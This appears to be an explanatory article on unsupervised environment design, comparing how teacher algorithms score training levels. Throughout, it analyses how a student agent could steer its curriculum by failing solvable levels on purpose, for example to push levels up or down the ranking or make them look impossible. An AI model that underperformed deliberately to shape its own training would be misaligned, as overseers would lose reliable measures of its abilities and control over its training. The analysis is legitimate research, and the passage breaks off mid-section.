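# How a learner can influence its own automatically generated curriculum in unsupervised environment design

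## How does a teacher algorithm choose a student's training levels?

Unsupervised environment design (UED) is a way of training artificial agents in which an algorithm, rather than a person, picks the situations the agent practises on. The agent is called the student, the algorithm is the teacher, and each situation, such as a particular maze, is a level. The teacher uses the student's results to pick further levels, so the mix of levels, called the curriculum, changes as the student improves. UED aims to make the student robust, meaning that a student trained on many well-chosen mazes should cope better with an unfamiliar one.

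Because the teacher reacts to the student's performance, what the student does on one level can change the levels that follow, whether or not the student benefits. Two separate questions are whether training favours students whose influence happens to benefit them, and whether a student could use its influence on purpose, for instance by failing levels it can solve. The answers depend largely on how the teacher chooses levels.

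### Reward, return and value

In reinforcement learning, at each step the student receives an observation, takes an action and gets a numerical reward, which is often zero. Its policy, written π, is the rule that turns observations into probabilities of actions, in practice a neural network. One run through a level is an episode, and the return is the total reward from that episode. Later rewards are usually discounted by multiplying the reward at step t by γ^t, where γ is a little below 1. Training makes actions that led to high returns more probable. Most of the methods below also train a value function, which predicts the current policy's return from a given state onwards. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (Jiang, 2023) gives these definitions in full.

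In a common maze task, for example, the student receives a reward only when it reaches the goal. The reward is 1 − 0.9 × M/T, where M is the step on which it arrives and T is the time limit, so a student that arrives halfway through the time limit earns 0.55.

An agent that practises on only a few levels tends to learn little beyond those levels. Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues (2018), in *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation*, reported that networks trained on a single video-game level usually fail on new ones, and that even slight changes to the familiar level can make them play badly. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, measured how many training levels agents need to generalise. They used Procgen, their benchmark of sixteen games with randomly generated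 levels, to train agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels and test them on levels held back from training. Agents overfitted strongly to the small sets in almost every game and needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test performance.

Training longer on the same levels may not improve an agent's performance on unseen ones. In *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, Keshari (2026) trained agents on 200 levels of the Procgen game heist. After 25 million steps, the agents scored 6.94 on those levels, compared with 3.54 for a player that presses buttons at random, but their return on unseen levels had not changed.

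The simplest method is to draw new levels at random, which is called domain randomisation. It works when the student can learn something from most random levels, but often it cannot. Blocks scattered at random over a grid hardly ever form a maze. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, describe a grid with a key and a locked door. In most random layouts, the door merely acts as another piece of wall. Only a small fraction of layouts force the student to fetch the key, and those may be the hardest to learn. A level's usefulness also changes during training, since one that was instructive earlier may now be trivial.

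### Free parameters and regret

Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, gave the problem its name and its formal shape. The developer supplies an environment with some features left open, its free parameters. In their mazes these are the positions of the start, the goal and up to 50 blocks on a field of 13 by 13 tiles. A particular setting of the parameters, θ, yields a level. A teacher is then a function

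Λ : Π → Δ(Θ)

from the student's policy (a member of the set Π of possible policies) to a probability distribution over the set Θ of possible settings. The original definition is slightly more general, because it lets the parameters change at every step of an episode. Influence is already present in this formula: feed in a different policy and, in general, a different curriculum comes out. Domain randomisation is the special case where Λ ignores its input.

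Deciding what Λ should return is harder. Difficulty alone is a poor target, because a teacher that picks the level on which the student does worst, which Dennis and colleagues call a minimax adversary, soon learns to wall off the goal. The student then earns zero reward whatever it does, and learns nothing.

Regret avoids the trap by comparing the student with what is possible on the same level:

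Regret(π, θ) = U(π*_θ, θ) − U(π, θ)

Here U(π, θ) is the expected return of policy π on level θ, and π*_θ is the best policy for that level. Regret is zero on a sealed maze, because the best possible return there is zero, and on a maze the student has mastered. It is large only where success is possible and the student's return is far below the best policy's.

A minimax regret policy is one whose largest regret over all levels is as small as possible:

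π ∈ argmin_π max_θ Regret(π, θ)

Leonard Savage proposed the rule in decision theory for choices where nobody knows the probabilities of the possible circumstances. A small example from Dennis and colleagues shows how it differs from maximizing the lowest return. The example has two policies and two levels, and success is possible only in level 1.

| | Return on level 1 | Return on level 2 | Lowest return | Largest regret |
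|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Policy B | 100 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

Judging only by the lowest return favors A, which never succeeds, over B, which succeeds whenever success is possible. Minimax regret favors B. Average return can also mislead. In a companion example, one policy earns 75 on each of five levels, while each of five rivals earns 100 on four levels and 0 on the other. The rivals have a higher average, 80, but each fails on one level. Their largest regret is 100, compared with 25 for the steady policy, so minimax regret favors the steady policy.

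A theorem in the same paper generalises the point. It applies when outcomes divide cleanly into successes and failures, the gap between the worst success and the best failure is wider than the spread within either group, and some policy succeeds on every level where success is possible. Under these conditions, a minimax regret policy also succeeds on every solvable level. This is because a policy that succeeds on every solvable level has regret smaller than the gap on all levels, while a policy that fails a solvable level has regret at least as large as the gap there. However, the theorem describes the policy at the end of an ideal process and doesn't guarantee that training will reach it. Regret is also impossible to compute exactly in most environments, because it requires the best policy for every level. Practical schemes differ mainly in what they use instead.

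### PAIRED: a second student as the yardstick

Dennis and colleagues estimated regret by training two students side by side. Their scheme, Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design (PAIRED), has three neural networks. The protagonist is the student the developer cares about. The antagonist is another student with the same abilities. The generator builds the levels.

In each round, the generator starts with an empty grid and places the starting point, then the goal, then blocks one at a time. Both students play several episodes on the finished level. The algorithm estimates regret by subtracting the protagonist's average return from the antagonist's best return, and uses this estimate as the generator's reward. Reinforcement learning then updates all three networks before the next round.

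The generator gets no reward for an impossible maze, because both students score zero, and almost none for a maze that both solve equally well. It is rewarded for mazes that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist cannot, and the easiest of these bring the most reward because quick solutions score higher. With the maze reward above, an antagonist that finishes in a tenth of the time limit scores 0.91, while one that needs four fifths of it scores only 0.28. If the protagonist fails in both cases, the generator's reward is over three times as large for the shorter maze. Once the protagonist learns the short mazes, that reward disappears and longer mazes become the best remaining source. The curriculum therefore becomes harder over time, even though the algorithm has no explicit definition of difficulty.

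Students can learn either from the environment's ordinary reward or from a regret version, which subtracts a penalty based on the other student's best return. Dennis and colleagues found that the ordinary reward led students to solve more complex mazes, but they used the regret version for their tests on unfamiliar mazes. In those tests, PAIRED students solved a hand-built labyrinth in 40 per cent of trials and a hand-built maze in 18 per cent. Students trained by the minimax adversary solved the labyrinth in 10 per cent of trials and never solved the maze, while students trained with domain randomisation solved neither. These figures come from five training runs with ten trials each, so the ranking is more reliable than the percentages.

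PAIRED also guarantees that the protagonist plays a minimax regret policy under certain equilibrium conditions. No player could do better by changing its own policy alone, and the generator and antagonist could not do better by changing theirs together. Training may not reach such an equilibrium, and the gap between two imperfect students can also differ considerably from true regret. In *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021) ran PAIRED on a car-racing task and found that the generator often settled on simple tracks that happened to suit the antagonist.

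### Prioritized level replay: choosing among levels already played

A teacher can also generate levels at random and focus on choosing which ones the student should replay. *Prioritized Level Replay* (Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel, 2020) introduced this approach, known as PLR. It requires only a simulator that can recreate a level on request, without a second student or a trained generator.

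At the start of each episode, the algorithm randomly chooses whether to use a new level or an old one. The simulator supplies new levels at random, while old levels come from a buffer of those the student has already played. The student plays the level and learns from the episode. The algorithm then uses the episode to score the level and stores the score in the buffer, replacing any earlier one. When the supply of levels is unlimited, the buffer has a fixed size and keeps only the levels with the highest scores.

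The score is meant to capture how much the student could still learn from the level. In the original version, it is the average size of the value function's prediction errors during the episode. Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel reasoned that these errors are small on levels the student always solves or always fails, because the outcome is predictable, and large on levels at the edge of its ability, which it sometimes solves.

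To choose a level for replay, the algorithm sorts the buffer by score, so that the highest has rank 1, and gives level i the probability

P(i) = (1/rank_i)^(1/β) / Σ_j (1/rank_j)^(1/β)

The temperature β sets how strongly the choice favours the top of the list. If β were 1, the first of 200 levels would get about 17 per cent of the replays. The Procgen experiments used β = 0.1, which raises each term to the tenth power. The top level then has 2^10, or 1,024, times the weight of the runner-up, and about 99.9 per cent of the total. Only the order of the scores counts, so a level with a tiny lead gets as much priority as one with a large lead, until a new episode changes its score. A small share of replays follows another rule, which favours levels the student has not played for a long time.

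On Procgen, with 200 training levels per game, PLR raised the average return on unseen levels by 28 per cent over uniform sampling. The gain was statistically significant in ten of the sixteen games. In Heist, the score rose from 2.8 to 2.9, a difference well within the noise. In two families of grid mazes, the replayed levels became progressively harder over training, although the algorithm had no access to a measure of difficulty.

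PLR began as a heuristic that made no claim to minimise regret. A year later, Jiang, Dennis and colleagues brought it into the UED framework by describing a general teacher with two parts, a generator that makes levels and a curator that selects among them. PAIRED has a trained generator and no curator, while PLR combines a random generator with a selective curator. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues also replaced PLR's original score with estimates of regret, arguing that raw prediction error can push the student towards policies with erratic returns. They proved that a variant of PLR that trains only on replayed levels yields a minimax regret policy at equilibrium.

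Random generation remains a weakness because it never builds on the good levels it finds. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang et al., 2022) addressed this with ACCEL, which makes small random edits to levels from the buffer, such as adding or removing a block. It keeps an edited level if the student's estimated regret on it is high. The method relies on the assumption that a small edit changes regret only a little.

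Recent work still builds on these designs. According to Mead and colleagues, replay methods generally outperform trained generators, but that advantage depends on random sampling finding useful levels. On larger grids with a key and a locked door, their own generator, which builds the level while the student explores it, did substantially better than replay, though training took roughly four times as long. Furelos-Blanco, Pert and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Fixed Tasks*, apply PLR and ACCEL to pairs of a level and an instruction, so that the curriculum covers what the student must do as well as where. Not all teachers aim at regret. Mitsides, Faldor and Cully (2026), in *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds*, have a language model write new levels as program code and score them by learnability, which peaks when the student succeeds half the time. They keep PLR's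 rank formula for replay.

### Where the student's results enter

In PAIRED, the student (the protagonist) influences the generator through its reward, which is the antagonist's best return on a level minus the protagonist's average return. If the antagonist's best return is 0.9 and the protagonist averages 0.5, the generator receives 0.4. If the protagonist had averaged 0.2, the generator would have received 0.7, and its next update would have pushed it harder towards building similar levels. The effect is gradual because each update changes the generator's weights only slightly, but it extends to levels that neither student has seen. If the antagonist does as badly as the protagonist, the generator gains nothing from the protagonist's failure.

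In PLR, the student's results can influence the curriculum directly after an episode, when the level's new score replaces the old one and the ranks shift. Under the rank rule with β = 0.1, an episode that lifts a level from second place to first raises its chance of being the next level replayed from about 0.1 per cent to 99.9 per cent. However, the student's results affect only how often known levels return, not what the random generator produces.

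ACCEL removes that limit. It uses the student's scores to help choose which levels to replay and then edit, and it decides whether to keep each edited copy based on the student's performance on it. The system of Mitsides and colleagues uses the student's success rates to choose an earlier level as a starting point, includes them in the text it gives the language model before the model writes a new level, and uses them to rank levels for replay.

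## Which parts of the student's behaviour change the next levels?

How a student affects its curriculum depends on how the teacher scores levels. Different teachers use the return from an episode, the predictions of the student's value function, its best past return on the level, or its success rate over several attempts. The same behaviour can therefore have opposite effects. For example, a student that keeps failing a level will get more of it under some scores and less under others.

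To compare the formulas, suppose that solving a level brings a return of 1 and failing it brings 0, with no discounting. A student has been solving one level nine times in ten, and its value function correctly predicts a return of 0.9 at every step. Then the student starts failing the level every time. The value function learns from past episodes, so it still predicts 0.9 during the first failure and predicts 0 only after many failures.

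### Comparing the student with a better result

Exact regret is the best possible return minus the student's expected return, and the student controls only the second term. If a student that succeeds on 90 per cent of its attempts at a level starts failing every time, its regret on that level rises from 0.1 to 1.

PAIRED's estimate is the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return. If the antagonist solves the level at least once in the round, this estimate moves the same way, and a protagonist that always fails again raises the score from 0.1 to 1. The protagonist cannot change the antagonist's return in that round, but over many rounds the two train on the same levels and so tend to lack the same skills. Mead and colleagues say this is why PAIRED does very poorly on mazes with a key and a locked door. An antagonist that has never needed a key will probably fail such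 mazes too, so the generator gets little reward for building them.

Replay methods usually have no second student. One common substitute is the student's own record on the level, in a score called maximum Monte Carlo (MaxMC):

MaxMC = (1/T) Σ_t (R_max − V(s_t))

T is the number of steps in the episode, V(s_t) is the value function's prediction for the state at step t, and R_max is the highest return the student has achieved on this level so far. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues proposed this score so that the target would no longer depend on the current policy.

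The latest return enters this formula only if it sets a new record. In the example, the score is still 0.1 after the first failure, then climbs towards 1 as the value function learns to predict failure. If the student had never solved the level, R_max would be 0 and the predictions would be near 0, so the score would be near 0 too. Later failures therefore raise the score only if the student has succeeded at least once, even by luck. The score also depends on the student's route, because it is averaged over the states the student visits. Spending more time in states with low predicted returns raises it.

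Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel warned that a level's score should shrink as the student replays the level, since otherwise replay could collapse onto a few levels. MaxMC scores normally shrink because practice raises the student's predictions towards R_max. But if the student keeps failing a level it once solved, that level's score stays near its maximum however often the student replays it.

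### Scores built from prediction errors

Three other scores compare what happened in an episode with what the value function predicted. They start from the error at a single step:

δ_t = r_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

This is the reward just received plus the discounted prediction for the new state, minus the prediction for the old one. A weighted sum of these errors from step t to the end of the episode gives the advantage estimate:

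A_t = Σ_{k≥t} (γλ)^{k−t} δ_k

The parameter λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later terms count in the sum. With γ and λ close to 1, A_t is roughly the return the student went on to collect minus the return the value function predicted. In the example, A_t is +0.1 when the student succeeds and −0.9 when it fails.

PLR's original score, the absolute value loss, averages the size of A_t and ignores its sign. The positive value loss (PVL), which Jiang, Dennis and colleagues proposed as an estimate of regret, counts only the episodes' pleasant surprises:

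Absolute value loss = (1/T) Σ_t |A_t|

PVL = (1/T) Σ_t max(A_t, 0)

The first failure therefore gives an absolute value loss of 0.9 and a PVL of 0. Once the value function predicts failure, further failures produce no prediction error, so both scores are 0.

If the student succeeds with probability p and the value function accurately predicts p throughout, a success contributes 1 − p to PVL and a failure contributes nothing, so PVL averages p(1 − p). The absolute value loss averages twice that. Both averages are highest when the student succeeds half the time and are zero when it always succeeds or always fails.

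This depends on whether the value function can distinguish the level from others. In most maze tasks the student observes only the few squares in front of it. Suppose it always solves one maze and always fails another that looks the same from where it stands. The value function's best prediction is then 0.5 for both. On the failed maze, the absolute value loss stays at 0.5 however long the failures continue, while PVL stays at 0.

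Mead and colleagues object that PVL favours levels on which the student does better than expected, when hard levels usually go worse than expected. Their alternative, Maximised Negative Advantage (MNA), measures how far the student ends up below the best prospects it had along the way. Let E_t^(n) be the estimate, made n steps after step t, of the total return from step t:

E_t^(n) = (discounted rewards over those n steps) + γ^n V(s_{t+n})

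G_t^(n) = max_{0≤m≤n} E_t^(m) − E_t^(n)

MNA = C × (1/T) Σ_t (1 − λ) Σ_{n≥0} λ^n G_t^(n)

G_t^(n) is the highest estimate reached within n steps minus the estimate at the end of those steps. The reasoning is that if the student passes through a promising state, the best policy could also have reached it and then done at least as well as the current policy would. In a deterministic environment with a perfect value function, the peak estimate is therefore a lower bound on the best possible return. The two sums average over different horizons and over all steps of the episode. The factor C is 0 if the student has never solved the level and 1 if it has. Without this factor, an overoptimistic value function could give impossible levels high scores.

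In the example, a success gives an MNA near 0 and the first failure gives about 0.9, the reverse of PVL. As the value function learns to predict failure, MNA also falls to 0. How the student fails also affects MNA. Walking up to the goal and turning away gives a high score, because the value function predicts success near the goal. Waiting at the start gives a lower score if the predicted value there was modest.

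### Scores built from success rates

Where every episode ends in success or failure, a teacher can do without the value function and count successes. Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, use a score they call learnability:

Learnability = p(1 − p)

They interpret p(1 − p), where p is the student's success rate, in two ways. First, p is the chance that an attempt produces a success to learn from, and 1 − p is the room left for improvement, so the product is an expected improvement. Second, the product is the variance of an outcome that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so it measures how inconsistent the student is.

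A level's learnability, p(1 − p), depends only on the student's success rate p, which the student controls. Constant failure brings the score to 0, but partial failure can raise it. A student that lowers its success rate on a mastered level from 0.9 to 0.5 raises the level's learnability from 0.09 to the maximum, 0.25. Similarly, *Avalon-M1* (2026) applies PLR's rank rule to a language model's training tasks and counts a group of attempts as 0 when all of them earn the same reward.

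An older family of teachers looks at change in performance instead of its level. Matiisen, Oliver and colleagues (2017), in *Teacher-Student Curriculum Learning*, choose among a fixed set of tasks by how fast the student's results on each are changing. After each attempt, the simplest version of their algorithm computes

r = latest result − previous result on the same task

Q ← αr + (1 − α)Q

and favours the tasks with the largest |Q|. Q is a running average of progress, and α sets the weight of the latest change. They use the absolute value because they interpret a falling result as forgetting, which calls for more practice. In their tests on adding decimal numbers, this improved almost every version of the algorithm.

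A student that suddenly gets worse at a task will therefore temporarily get more of it. If its result falls from 0.9 to 0 with α = 0.1, the paper's value, |Q| jumps from 0 to 0.09. If the student keeps failing, its result stays at 0, so |Q| shrinks by a tenth at each visit and has roughly halved after seven. The temporary increase in practice can still be large. One of the paper's selection rules weights each task by e^(|Q|/τ) with τ = 0.0004, so a task whose |Q| is just 0.001 higher than another's is about 12 times as likely to be chosen.

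Erratic results can prolong the effect. Gains and losses partly cancel in the running average, so a student that strictly alternates between results of 0 and 1 keeps |Q| at about 0.05. Another version of the algorithm draws one recent change at random for each task and picks the task with the largest change. In that version, the alternating student always shows the largest possible change.

A student that always fails makes zero measured progress, as does one that always succeeds. *Mastering Rate based Curriculum Learning* (2020) describes how this affects training on two tasks when the second depends on the first. While the student scores zero on both, the teacher samples them equally, so half the training goes to a task the student cannot yet begin to learn.

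The table applies each formula to the student that used to solve the level nine times in ten. The first column of numbers shows the average over its usual episodes, with γ and λ close to 1.

| Score | What the student supplies | Usual average | First failures | Lasting failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact regret | Expected return | 0.1 | 1 | 1 (higher) |
| PAIRED estimate, if the antagonist succeeds | Protagonist's average return | 0.1 | 1 | 1 (higher) |
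| MaxMC | Best past return, value predictions | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 (higher) |
| Absolute value loss | Returns, value predictions | 0.18 | 0.9 | 0 (lower) |
| PVL | Returns, value predictions | 0.09 | 0 | 0 (lower) |
| MNA | Returns, value predictions, whether it ever solved the level | 0.09 | 0.9 | 0 (lower) |
| Learnability | Success rate | 0.09 | 0 to 0.25, depending on how many earlier attempts count | 0 (lower) |
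| Absolute learning progress, α = 0.1 | Change in results | About 0 | 0.09 | About 0 (unchanged) |

### A worked example with four levels

A score affects training only through the rule that turns scores into choices. Suppose a PLR buffer holds four levels, which the student solves 50, 70, 80 and 90 per cent of the time, and the teacher ranks them by learnability. Rutherford and colleagues and Mead and colleagues both set the temperature β to 1 for ranked replay in mazes. At that value, the ranks have weights of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, and each level's share of replays is its weight divided by the sum of the weights. Now suppose the student stops solving the first level altogether.

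| Level's usual success rate | Learnability before | Share before | Learnability after | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 48% | 0 | 12% |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 24% | 0.21 | 48% |
| 0.8 | 0.16 | 16% | 0.16 | 24% |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 12% | 0.09 | 16% |

The failed level loses three quarters of its replays, and each of the others moves up a place. The original Procgen experiments used β = 0.1, which favours top-ranked levels much more strongly. With that setting, the failed level's share would fall from 99.9 per cent to about one in a million. PLR's second rule, which favours levels that have not been played for a long time, softens the effect. Mead and colleagues give that rule 30 per cent of the weight, so if all four levels had waited equally long, the failed level's share would fall from 41 to 16 per cent.

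With MaxMC in place of learnability, lasting failure raises a level's score instead of lowering it. If the student has solved each level at least once and its value function is accurate, the four scores are 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The order and the shares are the same as before. Lasting failure on the first level raises its score from 0.5 to 1, but its share stays at 48 per cent because the level was already at the top and shares depend only on the order. Lasting failure on the fourth level raises its score from 0.1 to 1 and its share from 12 to 48 per cent. Under learnability, the same failure would not have changed the fourth level's share, because the level was already last.

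In PAIRED, which has no buffer of levels to rank, the student's behaviour changes the generator's reward. If the antagonist can solve all four levels, a student that always fails the first one doubles the generator's reward for building it, from 0.5 to 1.

When levels are ranked by learnability, the student can control the ranking more finely by succeeding only some of the time. If it failed the fourth level just often enough to lower its success rate there to 0.5, that level would tie with the first for the top rank. A student that could choose its success rate on a mastered level could therefore place that level anywhere in the ranking, though training may not give it a reason to do so.

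### Why a level failed on purpose can look impossible

A score computed only from returns, success rates and the student's predictions cannot distinguish a maze whose goal is walled off from a solvable maze in which the student always stops short of the goal. In both mazes, the returns and success rate are 0, and the predictions eventually become 0 too.

Learnability, PVL and absolute learning progress all give a score of 0 to levels that the student always fails. This is useful when a maze has no path to the goal, since the student could learn nothing there. But a student that fails on purpose can also stop a level it is able to solve from being selected. If the buffer keeps only the highest-scoring levels, it may drop that level, and a random generator is unlikely to produce it again.

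A teacher needs evidence beyond the student's present behaviour to tell the two mazes apart. Exact regret uses the best possible return, and PAIRED uses the antagonist's return. MaxMC uses the student's own past returns, so it separates the mazes only if the student has ever solved the open one. MNA also records past success, but uses it only to exclude levels. The factor C stays at 1 after one success, but the rest of the score still falls to 0 once the value function predicts failure.

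An experiment by Rutherford and colleagues shows why a teacher cannot simply give high scores to levels the student fails. The teacher scored each level by the student's failure rate, 1 − p, which is close to true regret on a solvable level with a single reward for success. When the teacher could choose only among levels known to be solvable, its students did about as well as those trained on learnability. Without that restriction, they did poorly because the teacher favoured unsolvable levels.

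A path search can check whether a simple maze has a solution, but Mead and colleagues note that an exact check is often infeasible in complex environments. They tested students on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. Most randomly generated Sokoban levels are impossible, because a single unreachable box or square makes the whole level unsolvable. The teacher therefore has to discard most of the levels the student never solves, including some that are possible.

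The same confusion can arise even when the student does not intend to fail. Mitsides and colleagues describe students that, in the game Craftax, ignore a level's goal because other rewards, such as those for gathering resources, are easier to get. The teacher then cannot tell whether a level is too hard or the student is ignoring its goal. To fix this, they add a bonus for reaching the goal of at least twice the student's expected return in the ordinary game during the previous training cycle. This makes the goal the most valuable thing in the level, so a low success rate is better evidence that the level is hard.

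### Do the usual scores track regret?

The calculations so far assume an accurate value function. Rutherford and colleagues tested what PVL and MaxMC measure when the predictions come from an imperfect network. In their main environment, JaxNav, a simulated robot steers to a goal using distance readings. They tried the best student from their runs of PLR with MaxMC on random levels and selected 2,500 of these, spread evenly over ten bands of success rate from never solved to always solved. They ran the student on each selected level again, for 512 steps in each of ten parallel copies, and compared the average PVL and MaxMC scores with the success rates.

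MaxMC had no correlation with learnability and a slight positive correlation with success rate, whereas true regret would fall as the student succeeds more often. PVL had a weak correlation with learnability, but its values varied so much that levels the student had already mastered often got as much priority as those at the edge of its ability.

Averaged over training and three runs, students solved about 85 per cent of attempts on the levels in PLR's replay buffer, and 94 to 97 per cent on those in ACCEL's. Average learnability was 0.01 or 0.02, out of a maximum of 0.25. Much of the training therefore went to levels from which the students had little left to learn.

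Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the value function is the cause. The robot observes only part of its surroundings, which makes returns hard to predict, and prediction errors directly affect both scores. This is consistent with the formulas, since PVL would average exactly p(1 − p) if the predictions were right. MaxMC may also be affected because R_max can stay low on levels that the student rarely solves, until the student has a lucky attempt.

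These results compare different levels at one moment, so they do not show what happens when a student changes its behaviour on one level. A maze that the student used to solve and now always fails has the same current success rate as one it has never solved, but MaxMC can score the two very differently. The results do suggest that deliberate failure would shift PVL and MaxMC less predictably than the idealised formulas imply.

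Sampling For Learnability (SFL) does not use value predictions. In JaxNav, every 50 updates, the teacher runs the student on 5,000 random levels and selects the 100 with the highest learnability for training. Learnability is p(1 − p), where p is the student's success rate on a level. The student does not learn from these selection episodes, but its behaviour in them determines what it trains on next. The selected levels had an average learnability of 0.22 and an average success rate of 59 per cent.

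Rutherford and colleagues tested robustness by drawing 10,000 random solvable levels and measuring each student's success on the ones it found hardest. SFL did better than PLR and ACCEL in both JaxNav and the standard grid mazes. In JaxNav, PLR and ACCEL also did better when they scored levels by learnability instead of MaxMC, which supports the view that the score was the weak point. However, SFL's learnability score, p(1 − p), applies only where an episode either succeeds or fails, and estimating p takes many extra episodes.

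Leaving out the levels that the student always or never solves accounts for only part of the gain. In JaxNav, choosing at random among the remaining levels worked worse than p(1 − p) but better than PLR and ACCEL. A score that rose steadily with the success rate, and gave 0 only to levels the student never or always solves, also did clearly worse than p(1 − p) there. A score that approximated true regret but gave 0 to levels with no successes matched p(1 − p) in JaxNav and struggled in XLand-Minigrid, a grid world with varying rules and goals. This score is near its maximum for a level the student solves once in fifty attempts, but drops to 0 if the student never solves it.

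### Two revised estimates of regret

Mead and colleagues compared PVL, MaxMC and MNA inside the same replay methods. The table shows how often students solved hand-built test levels they had not trained on, as a percentage of attempts averaged over eight training runs.

| Method and environment | PVL | MaxMC | MNA |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLR, ordinary mazes | 75 | 83 | 92 |
| ACCEL, ordinary mazes | 87 | 86 | 91 |
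| PLR, mazes with a key | 3 | 29 | 84 |
| ACCEL, mazes with a key | 45 | 72 | 90 |
| PLR, Sokoban | 13 | 36 | 36 |
| ACCEL, Sokoban | 16 | 51 | 21 |

The differences are largest in the mazes that require a key. Domain randomisation, which does not select levels, reached 52 per cent there, more than PLR with either of the older scores. SFL reached 68 per cent. Mead and colleagues suggest that when a rare feature makes a few levels much harder, the final outcome of an episode may not provide enough information. MNA also uses the predictions made during the episode.

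Sokoban is the exception, where MaxMC tied with MNA under PLR and clearly beat it under ACCEL. Mead and colleagues propose that MaxMC does better when hard levels make up a large share of the levels the student has solved at least once. A preference for easier levels would then help.

Cho, Im and colleagues (2025), in *TRACED*, keep PVL and add a second source of information. They split the regret of a single action into three parts: an error in the estimated value, a difference in immediate reward, and a difference in what the future holds. PVL, they argue, addresses only the first. The third also depends on how well the student could predict where its actions lead, so they train a separate network to predict the next observation and include its error:

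Estimated regret = PVL + α × (average prediction error for the next observation)

In this formula, α is a weight. Because of the extra term, the student's route through a level affects the score even when its return is 0. A student that fails by standing still sees nearly identical observations, which are easy to predict, while one that fails by wandering into unfamiliar areas produces larger prediction errors and a higher score. Whether persistent failure raises or lowers the score depends on how the student fails and how quickly the prediction network learns.

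TRACED also gives a level credit for apparent progress on other levels. Its co-learnability term for level i is the average drop in estimated regret on the levels that the student replays next:

Co-learnability_i = average over replayed levels j of (earlier estimate_j − later estimate_j)

The teacher adds a multiple of this to the level's own estimated regret and ranks the levels by the total. The student's results on one level can therefore change the priority of another that it played earlier. PVL falls when a student masters a level, but also when the value function learns to expect failure there, so level i can be wrongly credited as good practice when the student gives up on level j.

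Cho and colleagues tested TRACED in grid mazes and in a simulation of a two-legged robot crossing rough ground. After 10,000 updates in the mazes, TRACED solved 22 per cent more test levels than ACCEL (a relative increase) and took about 6 per cent more computing time. In the robot simulation, 14.6 per cent of TRACED's buffer was challenging terrain after 10,000 updates, while ACCEL's buffer had none even after 20,000.

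The full method succeeded in 70 per cent of attempts across twelve test mazes and five runs, compared with 60 per cent without the observation-prediction term and 50 per cent without co-learnability. Results varied enough between runs that the difference between 70 and 60 per cent is uncertain. The balance between the terms also mattered, as multiplying the weight on the observation-prediction term by 100 reduced the success rate to 7 per cent.

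## Does ordinary reinforcement learning reward a student for steering?

Whether training pushes a student to steer its curriculum depends on which consequences of an action the training update counts. Standard methods count the rewards of the current episode but not the action's effect on later levels.

### How a change in policy changes average return

Let w stand for the weights of the student's network. Write Λ_w(θ) for the probability that the teacher gives level θ to a student with those weights, and U_w(θ) for the student's expected return on that level. The student's average return in training is then

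J(w) = Σ_θ Λ_w(θ) U_w(θ)

A change in the weights alters both factors. By the product rule, the gradient of J, which is the direction in which a small change in the weights raises J fastest, has two terms:

∇J(w) = Σ_θ Λ_w(θ) ∇U_w(θ) + Σ_θ U_w(θ) ∇Λ_w(θ)

The left-hand sum, or play term, improves the student's play on the levels it gets, with their probabilities held fixed. The right-hand sum, or curriculum term, shifts probability towards levels on which the student gets a higher return. Because the probabilities always add up to 1, the curriculum term depends only on differences in return between levels, and it is zero if every level gives the same return.

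Policy-gradient methods estimate a gradient from sampled episodes. Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025), in *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design*, write the student's objective as its average return over levels drawn from the teacher's distribution. They estimate the student's gradient from N such levels, with M episodes on each:

ĝ = (1/NM) Σ_i Σ_j Σ_t ∇ log π_w(a_t | o_t) Ψ_t

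Here o_t and a_t are the observation and action at step t of episode j on level i. Ψ_t measures how well the episode went from that step on, for example by the discounted sum of the remaining rewards. On average, ĝ equals the play term.

The probability of a whole sample, level and episode together, shows where the curriculum term drops out. That probability is Λ_w(θ) times the probabilities of the student's actions times the probabilities of the environment's own moves. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and differentiating removes the environment's moves, which do not depend on w. What remains is

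∇ log Λ_w(θ) + Σ_t ∇ log π_w(a_t | o_t)

An unbiased estimate of the full gradient would multiply both parts by the episode's return. Monette and colleagues' estimator includes only the part for the actions, because they treat the teacher's distribution as a separate variable with its own update. PPO, which they use in their experiments, limits how far each update can move the policy but also treats the levels as given. To include the part for the levels, ∇ log Λ_w(θ), the training code would need information about how the teacher would respond to every small change in the student's weights.

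Credit assignment has the same omission. Suppose a student fails an easy level on purpose, and the teacher responds with another easy level, which the student solves. Training makes the actions in the second episode more probable because they earned a reward, and those in the failed episode less probable because they brought a low return. Chance can push a single update in any direction, but the calculation does not consistently reinforce the failure for leading to the second easy level.

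### A student with an easy level and a hard one

Suppose a student solves an easy level with probability q and a hard level at most 20 per cent of the time. A success pays 1 and a failure pays 0. The teacher gives the hard level with probability q, so it moves the student on as the easy level becomes routine. Once the student has reached its limit on the hard level, its average return is

J(q) = (1 − q) × q + q × 0.2 = 1.2q − q²

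The play term is 1 − q, the probability that the easy level comes up. The curriculum term is 0.2 − q, because raising q replaces easy levels worth q with hard levels worth 0.2.

| q | Average return | Play term | Curriculum term | Full gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.6 | −0.2 | 0.4 |
| 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.4 | −0.4 | 0 |
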